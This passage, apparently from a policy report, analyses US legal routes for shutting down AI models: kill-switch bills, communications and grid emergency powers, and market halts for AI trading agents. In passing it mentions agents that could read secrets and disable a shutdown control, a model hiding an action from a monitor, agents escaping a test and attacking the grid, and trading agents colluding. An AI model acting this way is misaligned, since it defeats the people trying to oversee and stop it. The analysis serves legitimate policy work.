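Anthropic has promoted a different approach in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16. The government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would allow action before any harm, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly do. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak, and it would also have overridden some state laws.

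In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered transparency, assessments and security testing for the most advanced models, and would have blocked state rules for three years. The draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would stop states from adding new obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but the text was still unpublished a week later.

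| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | After a covered incident | Secretary of homeland security, with court review afterwards | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Anthropic's draft | If it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Anthropic said in October that it would rewrite the wording on state laws |
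| Great American AI Act draft, now the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No shutdown power reported | Not applicable | Introduced in the House, with a revised text promised |

California nearly enacted a shutdown law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely and let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, the law California passed instead, doesn't let the state order a model offline.

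Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills expire. The bill is still in committee, so there is very little time left. His prospects may improve afterwards, because Democrats won control of the House in November and elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest position there.

### Speed, due process and political misuse

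The Kill Switch Act lets the government act before it has to defend its decision, whereas Anthropic's draft makes it wait for a judge. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado leans towards more process, arguing that a developer should get written notice, time to fix the problem and a way to appeal. Officials would escalate only if the fix failed, and might restrict one dangerous capability before the rest of the model. She also wants officials to show first that the same capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign models.

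This would have suited the Fable 5 dispute, which ended after Anthropic built a fix. It would work badly if attackers were already inside a power company's network. Maldonado partly accepts this, since she makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. But officials in a hurry will nearly always believe they are facing such a risk.

Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. It is harder to assemble evidence that a judge without technical training will trust, and the government needs that evidence whether a court or an agency orders the withdrawal. A sensible compromise would follow the medical device law, which lets an agency order an immediate stop but requires it to offer a hearing within ten days. Congress could also make the order lapse unless a court extends it.

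The risk of political misuse is the strongest reason to insist on such a limit. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) calls the bill a way for the government to shut down AI technology "on a whim". That exaggerates, because the secretary would need a covered incident, would have to report to Congress and could lose in court. But models often do things their developers didn't intend, and the bill defines loss of control so loosely that a secretary who disliked a company could probably find an example. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) similarly warns that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use such a power, what it would do and when it would be justified.

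The lack of a statute hasn't protected companies from political pressure. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gave no end date and no way to appeal. A well-drafted shutdown law would protect a company better if officials had to use it, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't forbid them to send another export-control letter instead. If they did, a company could argue, following Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel case, that Congress had set the procedure for taking a model offline and the administration had ignored it.

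### Hospitals, backups and the security of the switch

A shutdown can hurt people who depend on the model. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. She expects careful customers to respond by splitting their work between several suppliers, which costs money but would make the next shutdown less harmful.

The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this. When CISA writes its general rules, it must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether customers could switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The clause on emergency orders doesn't include these requirements. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but doesn't mention the harm the order itself might do. A secretary could comply with the text by shutting down a model that had hidden one action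 from a monitor, even if emergency rooms were relying on it. Congress should require the secretary to weigh both harms and to leave essential users connected where this is safe.

A hacker who triggered a kill switch might also cut off thousands of hospitals and businesses at once. The bill keeps this risk fairly modest, because the company would keep control of the switch and the government would send it an order. Companies that host models can already turn them off. The risk would grow if the law led them to build a single control for everything, or if criminals could convincingly fake an order. Companies would need a secure way to verify orders at any hour.

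The model itself could attack the shutdown control. If the secrets that OpenAI's agents could read in July had included the credentials for such a control, the agents might have been able to disable it. Developers should therefore keep the control on separate systems that their models can't reach, and test it regularly.

### Models that no order can recall

None of these proposals would help much once a developer has published a model's weights. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that provide a hosted service or something similar, which probably doesn't include a website offering the weights for download. If the developer also sells access to the model, the secretary could shut down that service, but people could keep running their own copies.

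A strict shutdown law could also push customers towards Chinese models, a worry senators raised after the June order. Nobody can switch off the Chinese models that are open-weight. This is a reason to use the power rarely, but it doesn't justify leaving a hosted model online while people are using it to help attack a power grid. Open-weight models are currently some months behind the best hosted ones, so a shutdown can still deny attackers capabilities they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

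Maldonado argues that any required evaluation of an open-weight model has to happen before publication. Executive Order 14409 created a way for the government to do such evaluations, but a developer who doesn't want one can publish the weights without it.

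## Emergency powers over communications networks and electricity

If officials can't make a developer switch off a hosted model, they may try to cut off the electricity it runs on or the network connection it needs to reach users. The president has a power over communications networks that dates from the 1930s and 1940s, and the energy secretary has two emergency powers over the electricity grid. Congress didn't write any of these powers to stop software, although one of the electricity powers might allow the secretary to stop a model that is being used to attack the grid.

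### What section 706 lets the president close

The communications power is in section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 606). It treats radio and wire differently, which matters a great deal for AI.

Two of its subsections apply only while the United States is at war, and neither lets the president close a network. Subsection (a) lets him order carriers, such as telephone companies, to give essential communications priority. He can issue these orders directly or through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and a carrier that obeys is not liable for giving other customers lower priority. Subsection (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force and lets the president use the armed forces to prevent it.

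Subsection (c) covers radio and applies in a very broad range of circumstances. The president can use it after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality. He can then suspend the FCC's rules, close any radio station and have its equipment removed, or let a government department run it. The Department of Justice concluded in an opinion that the president could take over all the country's radio stations, or control any one of them to block messages that threatened national security.

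A serious AI incident could easily meet that trigger, since the president decides what to proclaim. But closing radio stations would leave most data centers online, because they connect to the internet mainly through cables. Mobile phone towers and satellite internet links are radio stations, so closing them would stop people from reaching a chatbot on their phones, and from calling 911.

Subsection (d) lets the president suspend the rules for wire communication, close "any facility or station", or put it under a department's control. He must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States", so a disaster or an ordinary national emergency isn't enough. The power ends six months after the war or threat of war does, unless Congress sets an earlier date. The government had controlled telephone and telegraph systems during the First World War, but that authority lapsed, according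 to a report to the U.S. Congress from when legislators were considering a replacement. Congress passed the replacement in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

An attack on American networks by a hostile government might amount to a threat of war, but criminals attacking hospitals with a downloaded model would not, nor would an American company's AI agents escaping from a test. A president could proclaim a threat of war anyway, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such judgments, but after an escape he would have to do so despite evidence that the cause was a software accident.

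Subsection (e) requires "just compensation" when the government uses or controls a facility. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low can take 75 percent of it and sue for more. The subsection doesn't mention compensation for facilities that the government only closes. The owner of a closed facility could sue under the Constitution, but the 1958 ruling against the gold mine owners would be a serious obstacle.

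A company that disobeys normally faces a fine of at most $5,000, though individuals can go to prison for a year. President Obama delegated most of these functions to the director of the White House science office in 2012, but the president still has to make the proclamation himself.

### Is a data center a "facility or station for wire communication"?

The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signs, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable between the points of origin and reception. The definition includes the "facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to sending them. An internet provider's cables and switching equipment fit it easily, although the Act predates the internet.

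A government lawyer could argue that a data center is covered too, because a chatbot's answer is writing, it travels by cable, and the computer that sends it is part of the apparatus. But this argument would also cover any office with a computer. A more natural reading separates the equipment that carries messages from the machines at either end, so the routers inside a data center are covered and the servers running the model probably aren't. A cloud company that rents out servers would have equipment in both categories, because it also operates a large network.

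The distinction might not help a developer much. If the president can close the routers, the model could still run inside the data center, but it couldn't reach customers, and agents running there couldn't reach anyone else's systems.

Congress argued about section 706 between 2010 and 2012 without settling how far it extends. In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a cybersecurity bill that would have let the president order emergency measures at critical infrastructure. Critics called the bill an internet "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a much cruder power to shut down wire networks, and that their bill would give him more precise tools. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access, which made such a power look worse. The senators' next version stated explicitly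 that it didn't authorize anyone to shut down the internet. Neither version became law.

The argument resumed in July 2012, when Obama signed Executive Order 13618, which contained the delegation to the science office. The order only assigned functions that section 706 already gave the president and couldn't broaden them, but some critics read it as a claim to control the internet.

The sponsors were probably right that the wording covers internet networks in a war, but that doesn't mean a president could shut down the whole internet. An order that silenced millions of people would face a much stronger First Amendment challenge than the one that blocked the WeChat ban in 2020, and the internet has no central facility to close.

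### What the FCC can do by itself

The FCC can't close a data center on its own authority. It licenses radio stations and authorizes carriers, and it can revoke those permissions after a proceeding. In October 2021, 18 months after opening the case, it revoked the American authorization of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, on national security grounds. The company had 60 days to stop the affected services, but the revocation didn't cover its data centers.

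The FCC has less power over internet providers than over telephone companies. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that broadband is an "information service", so the FCC can't regulate it the way it regulates telephone service. The FCC can collect reports of network outages and help carriers restore service, which would be useful in an AI crisis. Federal officials and carriers have had a voluntary procedure for shutting down mobile networks since 2006, mainly to prevent people from using phones to set off bombs. British ministers can have networks suspended in peacetime, but no American law clearly provides that power for wired networks.

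So outside a war, officials who wanted to disconnect a data center would have to ask its internet providers to do it. The providers might agree if the danger were obvious, but they would be breaking contracts with a large customer and would want legal protection first.

### Grid security emergencies under section 215A

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the electricity grid. The section defines a "grid security emergency" as the occurrence or imminent danger of a direct physical attack, a magnetic storm caused by the sun, or a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse. The event must also disrupt the grid, or be about to, with "significant adverse effects" on its reliability. For a cyberattack, the disruption must affect devices or networks essential to that reliability.

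The president starts the process by giving the energy secretary a written determination that identifies the emergency. He must promptly tell Congress what the determination contains and why he made it. The secretary can then order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. He should consult the industry, other agencies, Canada and Mexico as far as the urgency allows. A rule from the Department of Energy (2018) sets out the internal procedures.

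An order can apply to the national body that sets grid reliability standards, to its regional counterparts, and to "any owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure in the United States. It expires after at most 15 days, a much tighter limit than the one-year term of a national emergency. The secretary can reissue it for another 15 days at a time, but the president has to confirm in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed.

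A company that breaks a reliability standard because it has to obey the order hasn't violated the Federal Power Act, but it can still be sued if it was grossly negligent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must give companies a way to recover substantial costs that they reasonably incurred and can't cover through their prices.

### Shortages and sudden demand under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the same Act is older and used much more often. It applies during a war, or when the energy secretary determines that there is an emergency because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or facilities, or "other causes". The secretary can then order temporary connections between power systems, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. This doesn't require a presidential declaration or an attack on the grid.

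The secretary's predecessors mostly used this power for bad weather. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events that led to the power's use between 2000 and October 1, 2026, 23 of them storms, heat waves or other weather. A common type of order lets a power plant exceed its pollution limits for a few days. The department's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) includes a July order that let a generating unit in Maryland run for more hours than its environmental limits allowed. An order that may conflict with an environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

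Since May 2025 the Trump administration has also used section 202(c) to keep old power plants from closing. The first was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to shut eight days after the order. According to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen 2026), the department had never before issued a 202(c) order without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. It has since issued similar orders for plants in Indiana, Colorado and Washington State, some of which were not in working order.

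### Orders for data centers' backup generators

In January 2026 the Department of Energy began applying section 202(c) to data centers. A data center normally has its own generators and batteries in case the grid fails. If it switches to them during a shortage, the grid operator has more electricity for everyone else. The department's *Order No. 202-26-01* estimated that the country had tens of gigawatts of backup generation, most of it unused.

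Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued that order on the evening of January 24, as Winter Storm Fern approached Texas. It let the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, require backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort before or while cutting off customers. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, military sites and similar facilities. It expired after three days.

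By mid-October, the department had issued 12 more orders on backup generation to other grid operators and Duke Energy, according to its list, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). That count excludes extensions and two separate orders for Florida utilities. Seven of the 12 went to PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, whose territory includes the world's largest cluster of data centers, in Northern Virginia. PJM asked for one in May because it expected several days of extreme heat in Maryland and Virginia. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reported that PJM wanted to direct data centers with backup generation to use that generation.

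It isn't clear how often operators have used this permission. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generation ran in Florida in February, but didn't say that any of it was at data centers.

These orders are the closest the government has come to controlling AI companies' electricity supply in an emergency. They are meant to let a data center keep working while it takes less power from the grid, so they don't stop any computing.

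### The Campbell ruling and what happened next

Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for them in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The department had argued that the law defines an emergency broadly and leaves the response largely to the secretary (Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*, 2026).

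Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion read section 202(c) much more narrowly. The department must identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, and the risk must call for immediate action by the department rather than by the states. A possible shortfall at some unspecified time and place wasn't enough. Pillard treated the emergency power as a last resort, partly because the provisions just before it in the Act let states and utilities plan their own supplies and ask for federal help. States have also decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century.

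The ruling vacated an order that had already expired, and the plant is still open. On October 26 the department asked the court to rehear the case, and West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief supporting the request (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). On November 13 the department issued its seventh order for Campbell, which runs until February 12, 2027. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*).

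The backup-generator orders look safer under this ruling than the Campbell orders do. A grid operator requested each one, most lasted about a week or less, and each concerned a particular storm or heat wave. The January order is still vulnerable on one point, because Wright found that an emergency existed that winter "across the continental United States", and the court rejected that kind of sweeping claim in September. A judge could disregard that sentence and uphold the order because of the storm.

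An AI company might find the Campbell case only somewhat reassuring. The challengers won, but winning took almost 16 months, and the department then issued another order on the same subject.

### Which AI incidents meet either trigger

The two electricity powers are easy to confuse because the Secretary of Energy issues orders under both. Section 215A depends on the cause of the emergency, while section 202(c) depends mainly on whether there is enough electricity.

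| Event | Grid security emergency (215A) | Shortage emergency (202(c)) |
|---|---|---|
| People use an AI model to attack grid control systems | Yes, if serious disruption has occurred or is imminent | Yes, if it causes or threatens a substantial shortage |
| AI agents attack the grid without anyone telling them to | Arguable, because the act must be "malicious" | Same |
| AI control software fails by accident | No | Yes, if supply falls short |
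| Data centers' demand surges | No | Yes, if the surge is sudden and the risk serious |
| Data centers' demand suddenly drops | No, unless an attack caused it | Doubtful, unless power plants then fail |

It is unclear whether the word "malicious" covers an AI agent that acts on its own. The word normally describes a person's intention, and the developer of an escaped agent may have intended no harm. The government could argue that Congress wanted to distinguish attacks from breakdowns, and that an agent breaking into a utility's network is an attack, whoever or whatever planned it. That seems the better reading of a law meant to protect the grid, but no court has considered it. In practice, the president would probably sign the determination before anyone knew whether a person was responsible.

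Section 215A also requires that an attack has happened or is imminent, much like the test for a significant cyber incident. If a hosted model has shown attackers how to break into power companies, this requirement therefore isn't met until someone is about to use that help.

Section 202(c) would apply to accidents. If many companies' AI systems responded to the same signal by shutting down generators or buying power at the same time, a region could run short of electricity within minutes, and the secretary could order neighboring systems to connect and idle plants to start. The Campbell ruling wouldn't block such an order, because the shortage would be real and need immediate action. The court's reading would matter more for orders addressing the steady growth of data centers' demand, which states and utilities can foresee and are supposed to plan for.

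A sudden drop in demand can also disrupt the grid. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 60 data centers switched to backup power to protect their equipment, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Voltage and frequency rose because supply exceeded demand, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage down, but there was no blackout. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid standards, found that many of the data centers' protection systems counted the dips and disconnected from the grid after the third within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect them by hand.

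The Virginia event was not malicious, and the grid had a surplus of power rather than a shortage. The secretary could cite the "other causes" in section 202(c), but the D.C. Circuit tied the whole provision to inadequate supply. If a larger drop in demand made power plants disconnect to prevent damage, a shortage could follow and section 202(c) would apply, but a blackout might already have started. Grid operators have to handle the first seconds themselves, using rules they have written in advance.

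### Could the government cut the power to stop a model?

Section 202(c) almost certainly doesn't let the energy secretary cut off electricity to stop a dangerous AI model. It only authorizes orders to supply electricity or move it around. A government lawyer might argue that the model is one of the "other causes" of an emergency, or that the power to direct delivery includes the power to withhold it. But after the Campbell ruling, the emergency has to be about electricity, and a model that helps people make weapons or hack hospitals doesn't cause an electricity shortage.

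Congress has limited energy use before, but with different laws. During the First World War, under a 1917 statute, the federal Fuel Administration fixed coal prices and banned heating in certain buildings on Mondays, as Klass and Owen recount. Even then, the aim was to save coal for the war, not to stop what went on in the buildings.

In a real electricity shortage, grid operators can already cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse, and a data center could be among them. Cutting off a data center over an invented shortage would be as open to challenge as using the Defense Production Act to meet an invented need for computing capacity.

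Section 215A gives the government a better argument, but only when the grid itself is under attack. Suppose agents running in a data center are disrupting a power company's control systems and the developer can't or won't stop them. The president declares a grid security emergency, and the secretary orders the local utility to disconnect the building. A court would probably uphold the order because it protects the grid from the attack, it goes to a company that plainly operates electric infrastructure, and the secretary decides what is necessary.

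The secretary might try to bypass the utility and order the developer to shut the model down. No statute expressly grants such a power, but section 215A covers any "user" of critical electric infrastructure, and a huge data center uses the grid. So does every household, though, and Congress can't have meant to let the energy secretary give orders to everybody. The Energy Department's January order used "user" for organizations that run the power system, such as grid operators. A court might accept a shutdown order if the data center was itself the source of the attack. It would be less likely to accept one against a developer whose model had merely advised the attackers. An order to protect hospitals or banks would fall outside section 215A.

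Cutting the power to a data center may not stop an AI model. Backup generators would start within seconds, and a data center with enough fuel can run on them for a day or more. The secretary would also have to order the generators off, the opposite of what the department did throughout 2026. Providers usually run a popular model in several data centers, so they could move the work elsewhere. If criminals are running their own copies, officials would first have to find the buildings.

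Disconnecting a large data center could also endanger the grid. The biggest AI sites use as much electricity as a city, and disconnecting one suddenly would deliberately recreate the conditions of the Virginia event. Operators would need time to reduce generation to match the lower demand, which they might not have during an attack.

Cutting power to a data center could also harm its other customers. If the data center belongs to one developer and only trains and runs its models, a power cut would do little harm except to people who depend on those models. But many models run in cloud data centers, where the same building may hold a bank's payment systems, a city's emergency dispatch software and a hospital's patient records. The January order protected generators serving hospitals and 911 centers, but a hospital's own generator can't restore access to records stored in a building that has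 lost power. Disconnecting only the servers that run the model would avoid most of this damage, but the utility can't do that without help from the cloud company or the developer, either of which could switch off the model without a power cut.

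## Emergency powers over financial markets when AI trading goes wrong

If AI systems at many companies all sold at once and a market crashed, financial regulators could halt trading, change the rules that brokers must follow, and lend to firms that run short of cash. Disaster aid and rated orders would do little to help. But regulators' powers mostly cover exchanges, brokers and banks, and the developer of a model they all use is normally none of these.

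### Automatic trading halts

American stock exchanges use "circuit breakers", which stop trading automatically when prices move too far. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a single stock can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

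The whole market stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

These rules depend only on prices, so nobody has to work out whether a war, a typing error or an AI system started the fall. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

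The protection has gaps. The single-stock bands apply only during regular trading hours. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), derivatives such as futures and options have no matching market-wide breaker, although some futures exchanges stop when stocks do. The prospect of a halt can also encourage selling, because traders rush to get out before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts on January 4, 2016, and they closed its stock markets early that day. They did so again on January 7, less than half an hour after the opening, and regulators then suspended the system. AI agents that knew the American thresholds could rush to sell in the same way, but much faster than people can.

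### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company's automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in a joint report. The company had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

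At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and futures prices began to recover. Individual stocks took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from the securities' recent values, some at a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points but had regained most of the loss by 3 p.m.

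The market-wide circuit breaker then in force required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, so it did not halt trading. The present rule would have, because the S&P 500 was down more than 8 percent at its lowest point. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC approved pauses for single stocks as a trial that June and the present price bands on May 31, 2012.

Identifying the cause took much longer. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell. Officials could not have used an emergency power that afternoon if it had required them to identify the cause first.

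### What regulators can order

If the automatic halts aren't enough, officials have several other powers:

| Power | When officials can use it | What it allows | Time limit | President or Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC suspension of one security | The public interest and investor protection require it | Stop trading in that security | 10 business days | No role |
| SEC suspension of all trading | Same | Close the stock markets | 90 calendar days | President must notify the SEC that he doesn't disapprove, and can end it later |
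| SEC emergency order | An emergency, as the law defines it | Change or add rules for anything the securities laws regulate | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days with extensions | President can end it |
| CFTC direction | Reason to believe there is an emergency | Make a futures exchange or clearinghouse act | None stated | No role |
| Federal Reserve lending | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Lend through a program open to many firms | No fixed period | Treasury secretary must approve it first |

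Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC its emergency powers. An emergency includes "sudden and excessive fluctuations of securities prices generally" that threaten fair and orderly markets, or a major disruption to trading or to the systems that complete trades. A substantial threat of either is enough, so the SEC could act while prices were still falling. It doesn't have to invite public comment before issuing an order, and an appeals court can't suspend the order until a panel of judges has held a hearing.

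Section 12(k) excludes "exempted securities", which include US Treasury bonds, so it doesn't cover a large part of the financial system. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell sharply and recovered within 12 minutes, and a report by five agencies found no single cause. If AI agents caused a similar but longer episode, the SEC couldn't use section 12(k) to stop the trading.

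### The short-selling ban of 2008

On September 18, 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC issued an emergency order banning short selling in 799 financial companies. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. The exchanges added more companies, bringing the total to nearly 1,000. The SEC extended the ban once and let it end on October 8.

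Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that the ban reduced short selling in the largest stocks by about 77 percent, but that those stocks also became harder and more expensive to trade and their prices fluctuated more during the day. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, studied 30 countries and found that bans made trading harder and failed to support prices, except possibly in the United States. Christopher Cox, the SEC chairman who had imposed the American ban, said at the end of 2008 that it seemed to have done more harm than good.

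If the SEC banned AI agents from selling, it could remove some of the buyers the market needs, just as a ban on short selling can. Many short sellers are dealers protecting themselves against losses on shares they have agreed to buy, and they buy less if they can't sell short. AI agents may similarly be buying one stock while they sell another, so they might also buy less under a ban.

### Futures markets and emergency loans

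Section 8a(9) of the Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC intervene in an emergency, which can be an attempt to manipulate a market, a government act affecting a commodity, or any other major disturbance that "prevents the market from accurately reflecting the forces of supply and demand". The CFTC can then direct an exchange or clearinghouse to raise the deposits traders must put up, limit the size of positions, or suspend trading.

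The CFTC has used its emergency powers only four times, all between 1976 and 1980, according to Reed Smith's *A review of the CFTC's emergency powers*. The last was in January 1980, when it stopped trading in several farm commodities for two days after President Carter announced a grain embargo on the Soviet Union. In 1979, the Chicago Board of Trade challenged an emergency order, but an appeals court ruled that judges couldn't review it. Congress changed the law in 1982 to allow review. When oil prices collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, the CFTC declined to act because it concluded that the market was pricing contracts correctly.

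An AI sell-off could raise that question again. If AI agents sell because of real bad news, even a very fast fall may reflect supply and demand. If they all act on a fake news report, the case for declaring an emergency is much stronger. The SEC's definition is easier to meet because it concerns how far and how suddenly prices move.

The Federal Reserve can lend to firms that would otherwise have to sell more assets, but it can't order anyone to stop trading. Under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, at least five members of the Fed's board must vote for a lending program. Borrowers must be unable to get enough credit from other banks, and insolvent firms can't take part. The Fed can't design a program to rescue one company, and it must tell Congress within seven days who borrowed and why.

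The Fed can act quickly in a bank run. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023. The bank failed the next day, and two days later the Fed announced an emergency program for other banks. The Fed might have less time if AI agents moved customers' savings in response to the same rumor. A law dating from the banking crisis of 1933 lets the president suspend business at the Fed's member banks, but closing them all to stop AI agents from moving money would be extreme.

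### When many AI agents sell alike

Regulators have become more worried about this possibility in the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told British lawmakers that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

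The Bank of England is testing the danger in simulations. An April letter to lawmakers described work on "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Project Logos, run with the Bank for International Settlements, has AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets.

Most firms still limit what their AI agents can do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey of British financial firms. About 80 percent of those that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, and 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. The survey covers all kinds of financial work, so it doesn't show how much agents trade. The committee thinks agents still have a limited role in the most important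 financial functions but could worsen a crisis even if each one worked as intended.

Suppose AI agents at dozens of American firms read the same false report at 10:30 a.m. and start selling shares. Prices fall 7 percent and trading stops. Staff at the firms have 15 minutes to discover that the report is false and take over the orders. If they don't, the agents may start selling again when trading resumes, and the market may soon be down 13 percent, which would stop trading a second time.

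The SEC could use that second pause to issue an emergency order. Closing the market for the day would be simple but drastic, since investors who need cash couldn't sell. Requiring a person to approve every order from an AI agent would be more precise, but exchanges can't reliably tell which orders come from AI agents. A temporary limit on the size or speed of all automated orders might work better, because brokers could apply it without knowing what software their customers use. It would also slow harmless programs, and the 2008 ban is a good reason to keep it short.

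### Disconnecting an agent and reaching its developer

In a market-wide emergency, the SEC can almost certainly order a brokerage to disconnect an AI agent. The securities laws already regulate placing orders, and section 12(k) forbids exchange members, brokers and dealers from trading in violation of an SEC order. A hedge fund usually trades through a broker, so an SEC order to the broker would stop the fund's agent too. The CFTC would have to act through an exchange, which could cut off the member handling the agent's orders.

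One faulty agent at one firm may not disrupt markets enough to qualify as an emergency. On August 1, 2012, software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. An SEC rule already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block such orders. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule, but a fine comes too late to stop a faulty agent, so the broker or the exchange has to stop it in the first minutes.

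The Bank of England is researching "kill switches" for trading agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). Such a switch would have to deal with the agent's open positions. An agent that has bought shares and sold futures to offset the risk may be halfway through closing both positions. If the broker disconnects it then, a person has to take over quickly or the firm may lose much more money.

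Reaching the developer is harder. A government lawyer could point out that section 12(k) covers "any matter or action" that the securities laws regulate, not just certain companies. But the paragraph on compliance names only exchange members, brokers and dealers. A developer that sells them a general-purpose model isn't a broker merely because they use it to trade. If the developer sold personalized investment advice, it might be an investment adviser, which the SEC regulates.

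Bank regulators have a somewhat better route under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, which lets them examine and regulate certain services that outside companies perform for banks. These include bookkeeping and processing payments, so the law might cover a model that a bank uses for those tasks. Whether it covers a model that chooses trades is less clear.

The SEC's practical option is to order brokers to stop trading with a particular model. The developer could keep selling the model to everyone else, because the federal government has no general power to make it withdraw the model. The SEC's order would be enough to stop a sell-off if brokers knew which model their customers' agents were using. Many probably don't, because a customer can run an agent on its own computers and send the broker only the buy and sell orders. Regulators could require firms to record which models they trade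 with, since this information would be far easier to collect before a crash than during one.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. This is only partly true of the American emergency powers, which apply to prices and orders whether a person or an AI decides to trade. But they give regulators little control over a supplier whose model many firms use.

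### Cyberattacks on banks

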